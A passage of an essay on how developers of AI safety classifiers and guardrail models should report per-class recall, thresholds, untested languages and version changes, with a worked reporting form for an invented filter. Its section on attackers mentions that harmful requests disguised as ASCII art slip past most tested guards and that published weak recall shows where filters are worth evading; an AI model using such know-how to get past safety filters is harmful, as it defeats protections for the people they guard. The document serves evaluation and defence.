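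2. **Fix one operating point before the test and make it the default setting.** Otherwise developers can pick the best setting afterward, as the Qwen team did for each benchmark. Customers also need results for the setting they will actually get. The 78.6% recall in the Iris abstract is for a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe requests. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model flags 11.6% of them, and its F1 implies a recall of about 91%. Ovalle and colleagues chose the stricter threshold on the test items themselves, but they also repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which sets the threshold on one part of the data and measures recall on another. No model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points. This is a reasonable substitute when developers haven't fixed the threshold in advance.

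3. **Give the formula for every average and the list it averages over.** The published counts for *HazardAuditor* imply an F1 of about 88% on unsafe queries and 90% on safe ones. The mean of those two is the reported macro F1, so "macro" there refers to the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and the figure doesn't average over kinds of harm.

4. **Print the lowest recall of any critical class next to the headline figure.** Many people read only the abstract or the product page. The number of examples has to appear with it, because the lowest of several results is often low partly by chance.

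5. **List untested, merged and excluded classes, and account for every test item.** The benchmark behind Iris has 15 harm classes, and the paper evaluates 14. A harm can also be missing from the taxonomy altogether. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 46%. None of its 13 classes covers medical advice. Developers should also explain what happened to items without a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues count an unusable answer as an error, while Waibl and colleagues exclude it. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) has a clearer solution, a table with separate columns for harmful requests that each guard detected, missed, failed to judge or skipped. One guard, Nemotron-Guard-3.5, detected 3,737 and skipped 1,300 of the 11,024 requests. Its recall is 33.9% with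 the skipped requests and 38.4% without them.

6. **Give results for every language the product claims to cover.** Where a full breakdown by class and language would be too large, developers should at least report the critical classes and mark the gaps as untested. A single row may not be enough for one language. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They used them to test chatbots, and a chatbot's safety in the standard form didn't predict whether it would do better or worse in the dialects. Classifiers may have the same problem. OpenAI's *Technical Report* on GPT-OSS-Safeguard is a good example of stating a gap, since it warns that its multilingual test covers chat and does not directly measure classification under a supplied policy.

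7. **Estimate precision at a stated real-world prevalence.** Opitz gives a way for buyers to adapt the estimate to their own traffic:

   precision ≈ recall × expected prevalence / share of traffic flagged

A buyer can measure the share flagged by running the classifier on unlabeled messages. For the invented classifier's weapons class, 0.3 × 0.00001 / 0.000781 again gives a precision of about 0.4%. A buyer can't similarly calculate recall on one dataset from precision on another, so class recall is the more useful figure to publish.

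8. **Keep a dated record of changes.** An update can raise the overall recall while making a critical class worse. The record should list each version's class results, along with any change to the thresholds, test set or class definitions. OpenAI's document does part of this by dating its results.

### The form for the invented classifier

Suppose the invented classifier is now at version 1.1. Its developers advertise it for English and Spanish but have tested it only in English. They have declared two classes critical, self-harm and weapons instructions. The prevalences are the ones used earlier to estimate precision in real traffic.

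| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and test date | 1.1, March 2026 |
| Operating point | 0.5 for every class, the default, fixed before the test |
| Test set | 10,000 English messages: 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful, with one class each |
| Meaning of "caught" | Flagged under the right class |
| Headline figure | Micro recall over four harm classes (total caught / total harmful): 922 of 1,000, or 92.2% (90.4–93.7%) |
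| Lowest critical-class recall | Weapons instructions: 3 of 10 (10.8–60.3%) |
| Macro recall | Sum of the four class recalls / 4: 68.75% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 78 of 9,000, or 0.87% (0.70–1.08%) |
| Merged classes | "Weapons instructions" combines chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Not tested | Spanish, in all four classes |
| Excluded or failed items | None |
| Changes since version 1.0 | Harassment up from 752 to 760 of 800; weapons instructions down from 4 to 3 of 10; no other changes |

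| Class | Caught | Recall (95% interval) | False alarms | False positive rate (95% interval) | Assumed prevalence | Precision at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 760 of 800 | 95% (93.3–96.3%) | 40 | 0.44% (0.33–0.60%) | 0.55% | 54% |
| Sexual content | 135 of 150 | 90% (84.2–93.8%) | 15 | 0.17% (0.10–0.27%) | 1.49% | 89% |
| Self-harm instructions (critical) | 24 of 40 | 60% (44.6–73.7%) | 16 | 0.18% (0.11–0.29%) | 0.09% | 23% |
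| Weapons instructions (critical) | 3 of 10 | 30% (10.8–60.3%) | 7 | 0.08% (0.04–0.16%) | 0.001% | 0.4% |

The original advertisement promised protection against all four harms and gave the recall for harassment and sexual content. An honest version still fits in one sentence:

> In our English test, the filter caught 95% of harassment and 90% of sexual content, but only 24 of 40 requests for self-harm instructions and 3 of 10 for weapons instructions, and it wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless messages.

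A school that reads this can choose another product or add a second filter. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a free filter that checks a chatbot's replies only for encouragement of suicide or self-harm and for instructions on either. It is small enough to run alongside a general filter. But it checks each reply on its own and doesn't check the pupil's messages, so the school would still need another way to detect when a pupil is asking for help.

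### Who decides which classes are critical

If developers chose the critical classes after seeing their results, they could leave out those on which the classifier did poorly. A body independent of the developers should therefore set a short minimum list. Developers could add to it but not remove anything, and they would have to publish their additions before the test.

Two existing lists could serve as a starting point. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Waibl and colleagues built their classes to cover the first three and left out loss of control because it does not apply to tests of content filters. The Code's list omits self-harm and child sexual abuse. The MLCommons list of 12 hazards includes both, but it also includes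 defamation and intellectual property, where a single miss seldom does severe harm.

A sensible minimum list of critical classes would be weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, and suicide and self-harm. MLCommons could maintain the list, with advice from crisis workers, child protection specialists and weapons experts. Buyers would add their own classes, such as fraud for a bank or grooming for a children's game. Some choices would remain contentious, including whether to list manipulation. If the parties couldn't agree, developers could report the lowest recall of any class, although for some products that would draw attention to profanity.

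### Would publishing weak classes help attackers?

The most serious objection to per-class reporting is that it can help attackers. A would-be attacker who learns that a filter has 30% recall on weapons instructions can infer that it is probably worth trying to get past. How strong this objection is depends on the product and the type of harm.

Anyone can download an open model and test it in private, so keeping its recall secret gives little protection. Harsh and colleagues, for example, ran Qwen Guard on 154 requests from StrongREJECT and found that it caught only 84, while the four models ranked just below it overall caught all of them. A company that runs a classifier inside its own chatbot has more to lose by publishing recall, because attackers who probe the chatbot repeatedly risk being noticed and banned, and the published figure would reduce that risk.

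Even so, readers can't tell from a recall figure which wording gets through. Waibl and colleagues were much more specific, reporting that 17 of 19 systems detected less than half of harmful requests disguised as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). They put their datasets behind access controls, and Abdelnasser and colleagues provide theirs only on request. Publishing rates while restricting examples is a reasonable compromise for classifiers too.

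The objection applies mainly to weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, where some people will plan around the filter. Other classes, such as self-harm and most harassment, usually involve no such planning. A pupil who asks how to hurt themselves has seldom studied the filter's test results, but the school needs those results to decide whether to rely on the filter.

For those classes, developers could give different readers different amounts of detail:

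| Reader | Information on a withheld class |
|---|---|
| The public | Support, and an independent evaluator's statement on whether recall reaches a published minimum |
| Verified customers | Recall, false positive rate and intervals, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Auditors and regulators | The above, plus test items, individual errors and thresholds |

STREAM already allows something similar. Developers may leave sensitive details out of a public report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when developers did this.

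The scheme has weaknesses. If developers withheld only their bad results, a gap in the table would show attackers which classes the classifier handles badly, so developers would have to withhold the same classes whatever the results. Attackers can also read a public statement that recall is below the minimum. Evaluators could reduce this risk by warning customers privately and giving the developers a fixed period to improve the classifier before the public entry changes, much as security researchers often do with software flaws. A free service with anonymous users can't verify its customers, so small developers who use it would have to rely on the public entry.

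These problems are a reason to withhold exact recall for a few classes, but they don't justify withholding the results for self-harm or harassment, or running an advertisement that implies strong protection against weapons requests when the developers know it is weak.

### Different taxonomies and small classes

Critics can fairly argue that a "self-harm" row in one developer's table may not be comparable to the same row in another's. The models Harsh and colleagues studied have from four classes (ShieldGemma) to 23 (NVIDIA's Nemotron). Mo and colleagues describe existing taxonomies as inconsistent, and Abdelnasser and colleagues find no full consensus on how to define safety categories.

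The effect can be large. Ovalle and colleagues had two AI models check the labels in public benchmarks against the Iris policy, and they removed items where both models disagreed with the original label. That removed 100 of the 239 HarmBench requests. Iris's F1 rose from 77.4% on the full set to 99.6% on the rest. Since every HarmBench request is labeled harmful, those scores imply that it caught about 63% of the full set and 99% of the filtered one. (Both of the checking models were also competitors in the study.)

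A class table is still useful without any comparison, because it shows a buyer how one product performs under its own definitions. Headline figures are even harder to compare, since they average over different class lists without showing them. To make comparisons possible, developers could run a shared benchmark and publish how their classes map to its categories. Until they do, buyers shouldn't choose between two products by comparing rows from separate forms.

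Another objection is that small classes give noisy scores. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) describes a language model that identified the method of self-harm in 1,016 hospital notes. The model had a weighted F1 of 0.95 but a macro F1 of 0.76. It scored 1.00 on a method with four notes and 0.38 on a category with 11. Four out of four is compatible with a true recall as low as 51%, but readers can allow for this because the paper prints the number of notes next to the scores. For classes with fewer than 15 examples, a standard could require the count and a confidence interval, not just a percentage.

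### Redrawing the classes

Requiring developers to publish the score for a weak class gives them a reason to hide the weakness by changing the classes. They could merge weapons instructions with harassment, narrow the weak class's definition to the easiest cases, or drop the class from the taxonomy. In the tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a macro F1 of 0.556 over seven classes. Dropping the three weakest would raise it to 0.677 without improving the model.

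A ban on redrawing classes would go too far, because developers need to be able to correct faulty definitions, and the definition of "harmful advice", one of those three, was probably faulty. The record of changes could require developers to report results on the same test under both the old and the new classes when they switch. Readers could then see from the old rows whether a merger had raised a score. An outside list of critical classes with fixed definitions would also stop developers from hiding those classes by merging them into others.

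The form offers less protection against an easy test. Developers could fill the weapons class with 300 blatant requests and report a recall close to 100%. The Iris benchmark sorts requests into clearly harmless, harmless but gray, harmful but gray, and clearly harmful. Sorting requests this way and reporting separate recalls for the gray and the clear ones would make an easy test obvious.

The form should also name the source of the test items, including any model that generated them. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful prompts with a modified Mistral model, and in the first run a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. After they had another model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small Mistral model's score dropped to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. They suspect that it had detected statistical traces of the related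 model that generated the prompts. Even a complete form can't replace testing by someone who isn't selling a product.

### Choosing a product with one figure

A buyer choosing one guardrail from dozens needs a way to rank them, and a seven-column table for each can seem burdensome. Artificial Analysis leads with an average F1 for this reason, though it also concludes that no single guardrail is best. Waibl and colleagues refuse to combine their measures into one score. They point out that a system that catches 95% of harmful content at a dollar per call, with a three-second delay, is no substitute for one that catches 90% at a tenth of a cent in a tenth of a second.

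Buyers can still produce a single ranking if they set a minimum recall for each critical class, discard every classifier that falls short, and rank the rest by whichever figure matters most to them.

Suppose a crisis service wants a recall of at least 95% on self-harm and as few false alarms as possible. Of the 14 models that Harsh and colleagues tested, four meet the minimum: Qwen Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma ranks only eleventh by overall recall, but it flagged the smallest share of safe samples of the four. It flagged about 12% according to the paper's main results and 26% according to its confusion matrices, while the other three flagged more than 30% by either measure. If the service had seen only a ranking by overall recall, it would probably have rejected ShieldGemma without a trial. It would still want to repeat the test on its own messages, since all the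 safe samples were web text.
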